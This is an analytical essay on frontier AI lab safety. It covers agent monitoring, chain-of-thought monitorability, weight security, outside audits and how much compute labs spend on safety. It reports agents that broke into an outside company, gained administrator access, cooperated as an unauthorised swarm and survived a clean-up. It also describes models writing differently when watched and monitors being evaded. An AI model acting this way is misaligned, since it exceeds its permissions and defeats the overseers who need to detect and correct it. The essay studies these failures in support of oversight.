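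The rates are unlikely to stay constant. Better alignment would produce fewer cases, while longer tasks and wider permissions would give agents more chances to do something wrong. A lab could also keep the number down by flagging fewer actions, so a steady 50 cases a week would not by itself be good news. The most important number is how many dangerous actions the monitors miss, and a count of blocked actions doesn't measure that.

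OpenAI can estimate how many problems its cheap detectors miss by sending the second check a random 5% of the activity they did not flag. Each problem found in that sample represents about 20 in all the unflagged activity, so if the second check found three, the detectors would probably have missed about 60. The estimate covers only problems that the second check can recognise, and that check depends heavily on what the model writes down.

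### Why written reasoning is a weaker signal

The agents in the Hugging Face incident would have been easy to detect. They wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", discussed their plans openly and described themselves as a swarm. OpenAI's monitors were off, but the company concluded that they would have caught the first relevant activity more than a day before the break-in.

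Written reasoning is useful for monitoring because hard problems force a model to write down intermediate steps and read them back, much as a person needs paper to multiply two long numbers. A stronger model can take longer steps without writing anything, and one of those steps might be the decision to cheat. The monitor would then see an ordinary plan followed by an odd action.

Models now mix their reasoning with messages that OpenAI does score, so training a model to write acceptable messages may also teach it to write acceptable-sounding reasoning, regardless of what it then does. A model may write differently if it can tell that someone is reading, as GPT-6 Astra did in tests.

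OpenAI is losing what it calls "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It measures this during training and before deployment. The detectors that look at internal activity partly make up for the loss, since they do not need the model to write anything down. But OpenAI is still working out whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, which is why it takes the random sample. Actions remain visible whatever the model writes, but the harm may already have begun by the time an action reveals misbehaviour.

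### Whether anyone could take the weights

The theft of a model's weights would do more lasting damage than any of these incidents. Anthropic wrote that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its three cases, and OpenAI's account of the July incident mentions no stolen weights. But the July agents gained administrator access inside OpenAI's research network, which is the kind of access a thief would want. OpenAI's response included tighter control of weights.

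The main defence is to keep weights on restricted clusters, groups of computers that only approved people and programs can reach. These clusters offer less protection against an approved person who turns against the company. Transformer describes how an insider could use a model to help pass its weights to a foreign government, which would be easier with the versions researchers use for testing because those have no safety limits. Research secrets are also vulnerable to insiders. In October federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using or trying to use a concealed device to record conversations in an executive conference room, ETV Bharat reported.

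Anthropic has fixed 18,000 internal security issues, which is evidence of serious effort and of how many problems there were. Outsiders can't tell from the count how many of the issues a thief could have used, or how many remain. If Anthropic had found 99% of its weaknesses, about 180 would be left, and an attacker might need only one or two. AI helps defenders find weaknesses faster, but a thief with a strong model can search for them too.

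### An outside assessment

Most of this evidence comes from companies reporting on themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on more independent access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models, read their unedited reasoning, and see private information about how the companies used and monitored the models.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against a company's security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. The assessment period ended on 16 March, and less than four months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They came close to METR's description of a rogue deployment. Nobody had given them permission to work together, the leaders handling the response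 didn't know the agents were cooperating, and the group survived one clean-up before OpenAI shut the tests down.

METR disclosed that any company could have dropped out of this pilot without METR telling the public, and that companies could remove private information from the report. It also said it sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was hard to defend and not very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected such decisions. These limits would tend to make the report too favorable to the companies, so its warnings deserve more trust than its reassurances.

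### What stronger models could change

The incidents are good evidence that any single safeguard can fail, including the mechanism meant to stop a run, and that a lab with its monitors switched on can now notice an escape in minutes. Both findings come from models that left plenty of traces. A model that could avoid its monitors would leave no incident to disclose, so a year without disclosures could mean either that containment had improved or that models had become better at hiding.

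Ordinary safety tests can't yet distinguish between those possibilities. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. When the company compared behaviour in tests and in real use, it found, surprisingly, that models that often reasoned about how a test would judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing models, but a lab can't use them to determine how often a given model will misbehave once it has real access.

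Labs would learn much more from repeated trials of the whole system. Outsiders would instruct each lab's newest model to escape or disable its monitors, without warning the staff who respond to alerts. They would record how often the model succeeded and how long it took someone to stop it. If, over several generations, labs kept catching their models before the models could do harm, the case for contained development would be much stronger. If each new model stayed hidden for longer than the last, labs should hold the models back, however quickly staff responded to the alerts they did get.

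OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research study whether its models could covertly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and tentatively plans another assessment of several companies in late 2026. These assessments will be better tests than the first one if no company can quietly drop out or remove findings it dislikes.

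## What labs spend on safety now

Safeguards take chips and people, and there is no agreement about how much of either the labs devote to safety. Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Hinton wants a third of the companies' computing power to go to safety research, and Mowshowitz accuses all the labs of massive underinvestment. Anthropic estimates that it spends about 6% of its research compute on safety and calls the estimate conservative. OpenAI has published a higher figure, 20%, but it measures the resources used for monitoring.

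### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic spent about 6% of its research compute on safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). For AI-led research, the share was about 12%. The figures come from Anthropic's September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also introduced the company's index of AI-led research.

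Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If such mixed projects used 10% of research compute, counting half of that as safety would raise the safety share from 6% to 11%. But Anthropic classified the work itself, and some of what it counted as safety may also have made its models more capable.

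Anthropic's other caveat is that safety research may need less compute than training a frontier model. For example, reading records of an agent's work for signs of deception takes skill and a lot of time but few chips. If a lab had equal numbers of safety and capability researchers, and each capability researcher used 15 times as many chips as each safety researcher, safety would get one sixteenth of the compute, or about 6%. Anthropic's figure is therefore compatible with a much larger share of its researchers working on safety, but it isn't evidence of this.

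The gap between 6% and 12% is informative too. Let x be the fraction of research compute that went to AI-led work, and s the safety share of the rest. If Anthropic measured both figures in the same way, then

6% = 12% × x + s × (1 − x)

AI-led work used at most half of the research compute, because the safety share of the rest can't be negative. If AI-led work used a quarter, the safety share of the rest was 4%. Large training runs probably explain much of the difference, because they use enormous numbers of chips and count almost entirely as capability work.

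Safety got a bigger share of the AI-led work than of research compute as a whole, so the 12% is mild evidence against critics' worry that agents will speed up capability research and leave safety research behind. The figure measures only inputs, though, and the agents may have been less useful to safety researchers than to capability researchers.

One week is also a small sample. If a big training run had raised Anthropic's research compute by half that week, the safety share would have fallen from 6% to 4% even if safety researchers had used just as many chips. The week also ended three days before Anthropic began searching its records for break-ins, so the figure can't include the extra monitoring and checks that followed.

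### OpenAI's 20%

In August, OpenAI said that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The system then covered the riskiest work. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute.

An overhead of 20% does not use up 20% of a budget. If a lab has a fixed amount of compute and monitors everything it does, then

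work + 0.2 × work = budget

work = budget ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83% of the budget

Monitoring takes the other 17%. Li Gan assumes that the pace of capability research varies with the square root of its compute. If so, the lab's capability research would slow by about 9%, because the square root of 0.83 is about 0.91.

If monitors cover only part of the work, the cost is lower. Let c be the fraction of the lab's ordinary work that they cover. Monitoring then takes 0.2c ÷ (1 + 0.2c) of the budget:

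| Work under monitoring | Monitoring's share of the budget | Left for the work itself | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 5% | 95% | 98% |
| Half | 9% | 91% | 95% |
| All | 17% | 83% | 91% |

OpenAI has probably moved down this table since August, because by November it was monitoring its frontier models in most settings. It is unlikely to reach the bottom row, because some of a lab's biggest computing jobs involve no agent activity to monitor. In pretraining, for example, a model only learns to predict text.

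High spending on monitoring is not always a good sign. A lab may spend more because it trusts its models less and has to watch them more closely, and it could spend less without missing anything if it invented cheaper detectors. A lab also has to pay for more monitoring each time its agents do more work, whereas a research method that works may help with later models too.

OpenAI has given a price for its monitoring, while Anthropic has reported its monitors' coverage, delay and escalation rate. Anthropic's monitors block one decision in 47,000, and a separate system that examines records afterwards flags one or two cases in every 1,000, according to Infobae. These figures don't show which company monitors its agents more thoroughly for the money.

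Anthropic's figures cover research such as alignment and interpretability, but Ghaffary described them in news coverage as 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources going to "safety monitoring". This makes them look comparable to OpenAI's 20%, so a reader would conclude that OpenAI spends two or three times as much on the same thing. Neither company has published anything that shows this.

The 20% also doesn't account for delays. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. In the meantime, it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. Constantin notes that Anthropic saw no need to slow down at the time.

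### Resources that labs have moved

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told MIT Technology Review in September that 5% to 10% of compute had moved from training new models to safety. This figure measures the shift, so it gives little information about the total share spent on safety. A lab that went from 2% to 9% and a lab that went from 20% to 27% would both have moved seven points. Chen's figure may also include some of the monitoring overhead, so adding it to the 20% could count the same compute twice.

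Anthropic shifted dozens of technical staff, and later more than 100 others, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. If safety work depends more on people than on chips, these moves could matter more than a few percentage points of compute. Calculating the share of staff who work on safety would also require the number who did such work before and the number who still work on capability.

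The four jobs also have different purposes. Security engineers protect model weights, which are the company's most valuable property, so even a lab that didn't care about alignment would hire some. Moving 100 people into security could make theft much harder without helping the lab learn whether its next model will deceive it.

Where safety staff came from also matters. Moving an engineer to safety work slows the next model a little if they came from capability research, but not if they came from a billing system.

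### From shares to chips and dollars

Even a small share of a large developer's compute can support a lot of research. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates how much compute the biggest developers have, but warns that these numbers are more tentative than its usual data. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. They count the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them, for both research and serving customers (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

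| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps just under 2 million | Just under 20,000 |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | 17,000 |
| Anthropic | Probably 1 million or more | 10,000 or more |
| Meta's AI lab | Perhaps 1 million | 10,000 |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | 6,000 to 7,000 |

The Google and Meta rows are the weakest. They rest on Epoch's guess that each lab used roughly half of its parent company's chips.

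Anthropic's 6% applies only to research, so turning it into chips takes one more step. The company's filing for its stock market listing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At least $5.93 billion of that, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use, by the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The result is

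1,000,000 × 66% × 6% ≈ 40,000 H100-equivalents

This figure is probably too low for July. Epoch expected Anthropic's compute to grow about fourfold during 2026, which would double it in six months and bring the safety figure to around 80,000. OpenAI's entire stock was about 100,000 at the end of 2023, a few months after it promised a fifth of its compute to superalignment. A modest share of a lab's compute today can therefore be several times larger than a fifth would have been three years ago, although the models that safety researchers have to study have also grown.

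Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $360 million for safety compute over the half-year, or about 2% of Anthropic's revenue. Compute as a whole cost 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The safety estimate is rough because internal use includes work that isn't research, the sample week fell just after the half-year ended, and salaries, which may be a large part of the cost of safety work, are missing.

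None of these disclosures covers Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Even if Google or Meta published the share of its compute spent on safety, the figure would need careful reading, because both companies' chips also run advertising and recommendation systems, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies. If DeepMind uses a little under half of Google's compute, a safety effort that took 6% of DeepMind's compute would take less than 3% of Google's.

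xAI raises a different difficulty. It has since rented out one of its main data centres, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. If xAI's safety work stayed exactly the same, its share of the remaining compute would rise, and Anthropic's would fall unless it expanded its own safety work to match.

### What counts as safety work

A lab can also change its safety share by choosing what to divide by what. Dean and Larsen describe an invented lab that puts 64% of its compute into capability research, 4% into other research and 4% into classifiers that check whether customers are misusing its models. It uses 21% to serve customers and leaves 7% idle. The lab could describe its safety effort in any of these ways:

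| What the lab counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4% |
| Other research | Research compute | 6% |
| Other research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Other research and misuse classifiers | Compute in use, except for serving customers | 11% |

Every row is accurate, and the highest figure is nearly three times the lowest. The figure in the second row happens to match Anthropic's and uses the same kind of denominator.

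The harder problem is classifying research as safety or capability work. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it safer and also easier to sell. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it improves capability at all, even when it also helps safety. Anthropic's rule, as Soni describes it, was looser, since it counted work as capability research when it helped both equally. A project that was mostly about safety but helped capability a little would probably count as safety at Anthropic and as capability under Dean and Larsen's rule. If Anthropic had used their rule, its safety share would almost certainly have been below 6%.

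Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain the reason for such a strict rule in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that labs use for capability research, and a lab under such a limit has an incentive to relabel its projects. They would therefore rather count harmless work as capability research than let work that speeds up AI go uncounted. They say the most robust definition would count everything a lab does as capability research, but they propose a narrower one, partly so that labs can use their remaining compute to improve safety.

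Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This is sensible for a limit on capability research, but a measure of safety effort that did the same would miss work that depends on people, such as reading agents' records or writing a safety case. A lab would need one count to show that it was obeying a limit and another to show how much safety work it was doing.

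### Proposed measurements

Dean and Larsen want each lab to log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, when it ran and what code or data it used. The lab would sort the jobs into categories, using AI and human reviewers, and publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects from outside the capability category, with bigger projects more likely to appear. Outsiders could then judge whether the projects labeled as safety were really safety work. A third-party auditor would check the whole disclosure.

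Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand a determined effort to cheat, but they think auditors could use additional measures to keep the error to about 6% even then. That is accurate enough for their purpose, which is to confirm that a lab has cut capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%. But if they mean six percentage points of a lab's compute, the error could be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share, and an auditor could not reliably tell a lab that used 2% of its compute for safety from one that used 8%.

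Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how AI is changing AI research. Compute is one of them, and several of the others would fill gaps that a compute share leaves. A count of researchers would show whether a lab with little safety compute has many people working on safety. The capital share, the part of research spending that goes to things like chips instead of wages, would show how far the lab is replacing people with machines. Records of how researchers spend their time could show whether they use the hours agents save them to review the agents' work or to start more experiments.

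Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If a lab's safety compute doubled while its safety staff halved, the compute figure alone would look like progress and the headcount alone like neglect, but together they would suggest that the lab was handing safety research to AI. To learn how well AI was doing that research, Chan and colleagues want companies to track whether automation is helping safety research as much as capability research. The easiest ways are to test AI systems on both kinds of work and to survey staff on both kinds of team. Controlled trials that compare people with AI would be better evidence but would take far more effort.

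They also warn that having enough resources doesn't guarantee good results. A lab may have the experts and monitoring tools to oversee its research and still not use them, because oversight costs money or somebody is careless. In July, for example, OpenAI already had monitors but didn't run them on the tests that went wrong, which spending figures would not have shown.

Labs may not want competitors to see all of this. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect the most sensitive numbers, including how labs divide their compute and spending, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Totals would show whether labs as a group were putting more into safety, but they could conceal a lab that did very little. Outside researchers could estimate headcounts and compute from public sources, as Epoch AI does for compute.

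Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor figures like its own, and expects the numbers to change if labs coordinate on pacing. To establish how much labs spend now, though, all five big developers would have to report on the same few months under one definition, list research, monitoring and security separately, and count staff as well as chips. The staff figures would make it possible to test Anthropic's caveat that safety work needs people more than chips. If a quarter or more of a lab's researchers worked on safety, a 6% share of compute would look much less like neglect, but if only around 6% did, the lab could no longer use that caveat to explain its low compute share.

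## How much safety work would be enough

Calls for more safety work range from a third of research budgets to a slowdown of many years, but none bases its figure on how much safety work a new AI model needs. A simple model of research can't determine that amount, but it shows how much safety research a given share of the budget would produce, and what would have to be true for a third or a half to be enough.

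### Research as labour and compute

Progress in AI software comes mostly from trial and error. Researchers, whether people or AI agents, think of ideas and write the code to test them, and research compute runs the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that each input is useful only as far as the other allows. Researchers without chips never learn which of their ideas work, and chips without researchers have nothing worth running. Tadepalli models this as

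progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Doubling labour alone speeds progress up by 46%, doubling compute alone speeds it up by 37%, and doubling both doubles it.

The formula comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He is unsure of the exponents and finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order. He expects the formula to hold only while the inputs grow by less than about thirtyfold.

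Greenblatt was describing research that makes models more capable, and he doesn't claim that safety research follows the same law. The calculations below assume that it does, and that all of a lab's research is either safety or capability work.

To compare the two kinds of research, divide safety's share of each input by capability's share, raise each result to its exponent, and multiply. A lab that gives safety 6% of its compute and 20% of its research staff gets

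(20 ÷ 80)^0.55 × (6 ÷ 94)^0.45 ≈ 0.47 × 0.29 ≈ 0.14

so it does 0.14 units of safety research for every unit of capability research. The 6% is Anthropic's compute share, and the 20% is invented.

| Safety's share of compute | Safety's share of staff | Safety research per unit of capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 0.06 |
| 6% | 20% | 0.14 |
| 12% | 20% | 0.19 |
| 33% | 33% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |

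Anthropic says that safety research may need people more than chips, and the second row partly supports this, since the larger staff more than doubles the output. But making up for a shortage of chips soon takes most of a lab's researchers. If safety got 6% of the compute, a lab would have to move 73% of its researchers to safety to produce half a unit, the same as it would get from a third of both inputs. Producing a full unit would take about 90% of them.

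The exponents matter less than one might expect. With Greenblatt's alternative exponents, the figure in the second row ranges from 0.10 to 0.17. Even if safety research needed very little compute, with an exponent of 0.9 on labour and 0.1 on compute, the figure would be 0.22.

How easily people and chips can replace each other is a bigger unknown. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of a model and got opposite answers, with labour largely able to replace compute in one but not in the other. If the two couldn't replace each other at all, the figure in the second row would fall to 0.06 and the extra staff would be left waiting for chips. If they replaced each other perfectly, it would rise to 0.17.

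*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives compute a larger role. In its model, spending on compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms, so time horizons grow in proportion to compute. If safety research works the same way, a lab can judge its safety effort almost entirely by the share of its chips that goes to safety.

### The safety work that each advance creates

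A ratio of 0.14 might be ample or hopeless. It depends on how much safety research each unit of capability research makes necessary. Call that amount k. A lab's safety work keeps up if the ratio in the table is at least k, and a lab that splits staff and compute in the same way therefore needs to give safety a share of

k ÷ (1 + k)

If k is 0.05, 5% is enough and Anthropic already devotes slightly more than it needs to. If k is 0.5, the lab needs a third, which is the share Bengio and colleagues asked for. Equal resources are exactly enough if k is 1, and the lab needs two thirds if k is 2.

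Much of the argument about shares is about the size of k. It should be small if most safety methods carry over from one model to the next, because the lab then only has to patch what breaks, and large if each generation brings new kinds of deception and gets past the old tests. Pachocki's report that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting weaker points towards a larger k, though it concerns one method at one company.

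A lab that has fallen behind on safety needs to give it a larger share of research than the share that would only keep pace. Suppose k is 0.5 and a lab has spent a year giving safety 6% of its research. It needed safety work equal to 47% of a year's research, so it is behind by 41%. Raising the share to a third would let safety keep pace from then on, but the backlog would remain. Splitting research equally between safety and capabilities would clear it in about 20 months. Stopping capability research and putting everyone on safety would clear it in about five months, if the capability researchers were as good at the new work.

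This arithmetic leaves out diminishing returns. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra says that researchers take the easy ideas first, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. A lab has to keep adding labour or compute to hold its pace. Safety research may have more easy ideas left because fewer people have worked on it, and if so, the first extra money would achieve more than the formula suggests. A lab that multiplied its safety effort by eight in one go would use up those ideas much sooner.

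### What more people can't speed up

Greenblatt's formula measures labour by speed. Four times the labour means everyone at the company gets four hours of work done in each hour, at everything from coding to meetings. Hiring four times as many people with the same skills would help much less, since they would have to divide up the work and keep one another informed. Similarly, Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have matched its recent speed-up by hiring any number of people.

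A safety team with 6% of the staff probably does somewhat better than the table's 0.06, because small teams waste less effort on coordination. For the same reason, it gains less from each added person than the table implies. Hiring also depends on finding qualified people, and Carlsmith already considers human alignment researchers too scarce. A lab can retrain its capability researchers, but that takes time.

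Some work also has to happen in order, since researchers can't test a fix before they have trained the model that contains it. Suppose that making one new model safe takes today's safety team 12 weeks, and that four of those weeks are steps that have to wait for one another. The lab can split the other eight weeks of work among as many people and chips as it likes:

time = 4 weeks + 8 weeks ÷ (new safety share ÷ 6%)

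| Safety share | Time to make one model safe |
|---|---|
| 6% | 12 weeks |
| 12% | 8 weeks |
| 33% | 5.4 weeks |
| 50% | 5.0 weeks |
| 100% | 4.5 weeks |

The numbers are invented, but any job with a fixed sequence of steps gives a curve of this shape. The first doubling saves a month, while going from a third to a half saves about three days.

Whether five weeks is fast enough depends on how often new models arrive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, roughly one every six weeks. METR also saw no significant bottleneck to further progress. In the example, a lab on that schedule would fall behind if it devoted 12% of its resources to safety, but would keep up if it devoted a third. If new models came every four weeks, the lab would fall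 behind even if it devoted all its resources to safety, and could keep up only by slowing development.

A waiting period addresses this problem directly. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety work, so safety researchers can use a new model while capability researchers use older ones, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes. Two weeks would cover half of the steps that have to happen in order. Amodei's proposed 60 days would be enough to finish all the work at a 12% share, and 90 days would be enough even at 6%. A lab could therefore shorten the wait by putting more into safety work. With a small safety effort, the wait would be longer than the six weeks between models, so the safety team would still be working on one model when the next arrived.

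### When agents do the safety research

AI agents can shorten the steps that hiring can't, because a researcher with good agents thinks, reads and writes code faster. How much faster is disputed. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the speedup from Claude Mythos Preview was about 1.55 times, after Anthropic had reported a staff survey suggesting four times. By November, Cotra thought ten times was a reasonable guess for Anthropic's newest models.

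Cotra's estimate starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. A model's capability depends on training compute and on how well the software uses it. Training compute isn't growing any faster than before, so software has to be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra treats labour and compute as equally important to software progress, so labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Diminishing returns raise the figure to about ten times.

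If agents speed up safety research and capability research by the same factor, the ratios in the first table don't change. Suppose instead that they make capability researchers ten times as fast and safety researchers only five times as fast. Equal shares would then give safety

(5 ÷ 10)^0.55 ≈ 0.68

of a unit for each unit of capability research, and a lab would have to give safety 59% of both inputs to get back to one. The result is the same if agents work equally fast on safety but people have to throw away half of what they produce. That could easily happen, since safety results are harder to check. The agents may also be the systems whose honesty is in question.

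A lab that relies on agents can also let safety's share of its research compute shrink without cutting anything, if it buys more chips and uses them all for capability work. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers give a lab a strong reason to buy more research compute, since otherwise they would have more ideas than they could test.

Agents could still be better at safety research than at capability research. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that could advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. If such a system were unusually good at alignment, a lab could make substantial progress on it with a modest share of its compute.

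### What the risk would justify

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, bases its answer on what reducing the risk is worth to the people who face it. It first compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to the disease, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per head.

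In Jones's model, society will develop AI whatever it spends on safety, and there is a single chance of extinction at the end of a set period. His baseline is a period of ten years and a 1% risk, half of which money could remove. He assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. If n is total spending measured in years of GDP, then

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^n

Although he gives no weight to future generations, the best policy in his model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the whole decade. According to the formula (n is then 1.58), this reduces the risk only from 1% to about 0.67%. It is still worth the money because lives are valued so highly in the model.

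| What Jones changes | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Five years until the risk arrives | 16.9% |
| Twenty years until the risk arrives | 10.2% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with random values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% of runs, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%.

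These sums are for a whole economy, so a lab can't use them to set its own safety share. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about 16 times what Anthropic spends on all its computing, judging by the first half of 2026. Jones's results suggest that if safety money works at all well, the labs' whole budgets would be too small, and governments would have to pay for much of the work. He raises the idea of taxing AI chips to fund it.

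The answer depends on how effective the spending is, and Jones had no data on that. In his baseline, the best amount falls to zero if spending is five times less effective. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the model for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. The model also can't show whether slowing down would be better than spending more, because the date of the danger is fixed in each run. The last rows of the table are relevant, though. They show that with twenty years instead of five, society could spend a smaller share of GDP each year because it could spread the spending over more years.

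### When to spend it

A lab can also give safety the right share on average but at the wrong times. For example, a lab might expect a year of ordinary progress, followed by six months in which agents make its researchers four times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, each of those six months would bring 2.15 times as much research as an ordinary month. The lab could give safety a steady 21% throughout, or 6% in the first year and 50% in the last six months, which is the same average share over the 18 months. The steady plan would produce as much safety research as the whole lab does in 5.1 ordinary months, and the late plan would produce 7.2 months' worth, or 40% more.

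The late plan assumes that the six months of faster research will actually come. If the models became dangerous after only two, the steady plan would have produced 3.4 months' worth of work and the late plan 2.9. The fast period might well be short. Cotra warns that if Anthropic's speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Some work also takes a long time even with agents, such as building tests that separate good safety research from bad, so a lab that planned to spend late would want to spend its early money on that.

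In March 2025, the research group Forethought proposed a rule of this kind in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*. The paper sets no safety share for ordinary times. It proposes that labs watch for a doubling in the pace of software progress compared with 2020 to 2023, and pause when they see one unless they have strong protections in place. One such protection would be a commitment to use, for example, more than twice as much compute for running agents on alignment as on capability research, not counting training compute or customers' use.

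In the terms of the formula, that rule would give safety two thirds of the agents' labour. If experiments still followed Anthropic's 6% split, the result would be

2^0.55 × (6 ÷ 94)^0.45 ≈ 0.42

so the safety agents would do less than half as much research as the capability agents, mainly because they would lack chips on which to test their ideas. A rule about agents needs to cover experiments too.

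Anthropic may already have reached Forethought's warning sign. The full test is three years' worth of progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI, but six months at double speed is enough if AI is very likely the cause. METR dates Anthropic's doubling from October 2025, so the six months are long past. The cause is less certain. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the likely growth in research compute. METR also compared Anthropic's pace with 2024 and 2025, which is a different baseline from Forethought's.

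Forethought calls its number "somewhat arbitrary" and is less sure of this protection than of any other, partly because alignment work is hard to separate from other work. A lab could also drop the commitment if it risked falling behind a less careful competitor. In a close race, that risk might be present most of the time.

How much a slowdown helps also depends on timing. If safety gets a 6% share, the extra year that Amodei wants would allow about as much safety research as two months at a one-third share. The year would still be better for work that has to be done in sequence.

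### When equal shares would be enough

An equal split of staff and compute between safety and capability research would be enough for a lab if each unit of capability research created no more than one unit of safety work, and if agents helped safety researchers as much as they helped everyone else. The lab would also have to finish any safety work that must be done in sequence before its next model arrived. A lab that started with a backlog would need each unit of capability research to create well under one unit of safety work, or would need to stop capability research for some months.

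If the safety steps take longer than the gap between models, no share of resources is enough, and only a slower pace helps. If k is well above 1, an equal split is not enough, but a larger share for safety would be.

Equal shares would be wasteful if k were small and the lab had little catching up to do. They could also be wasteful with a large k if the safety team couldn't find enough good people to use the chips. In the 12-week example, moving from a third to a half would cut capability research by a quarter to save three days on each model. A lab might still want the slower pace for its own sake, but then it would do better to slow down openly than to buy chips its safety team can't use.

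Labs could measure most of this now. For each new model, a lab could record the staff hours and compute its safety work took, and how much of the last model's safety work it could reuse. Over several generations, these records would give a rough value for k and show whether it was rising. The lab could also time the longest chain of steps that had to be done in order, and compare it with the time between models. To find out whether agents help safety and capability research equally, it could give some teams of each kind its newest model a few weeks before the others, and have outsiders judge the results without knowing which teams had early access.

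The most useful experiment would be to double one safety team's compute for three months and see how much sooner it finished its work. If the time fell by nearly half, compute was the limit, and there would be a strong case for giving safety a much larger share of it. If the time barely changed, the lab would need better researchers or a slower schedule rather than more compute. OpenAI has already moved 5% to 10% of its compute from training to safety, so it may have some of this evidence.

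## Whether labs slow down when it costs them

Every plan for pacing AI development relies on companies holding back models they could use or sell. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that Altman promised in August that OpenAI "will act unilaterally" until the field agrees on safety standards. The newsletter Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside a company can tell whether it has really paused. Lifland accepts that the labs have slowed but calculates that Anthropic's latest steps delay dangerous AI by only days or weeks.

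### OpenAI's pauses

Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided job by job which work could resume. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, with no end date.

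OpenAI said it paused because of the break-in and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have a critical level of hacking ability. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Safety and alignment jobs moved to the secured systems first, so other research waited longer. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), a Chinese business news report.

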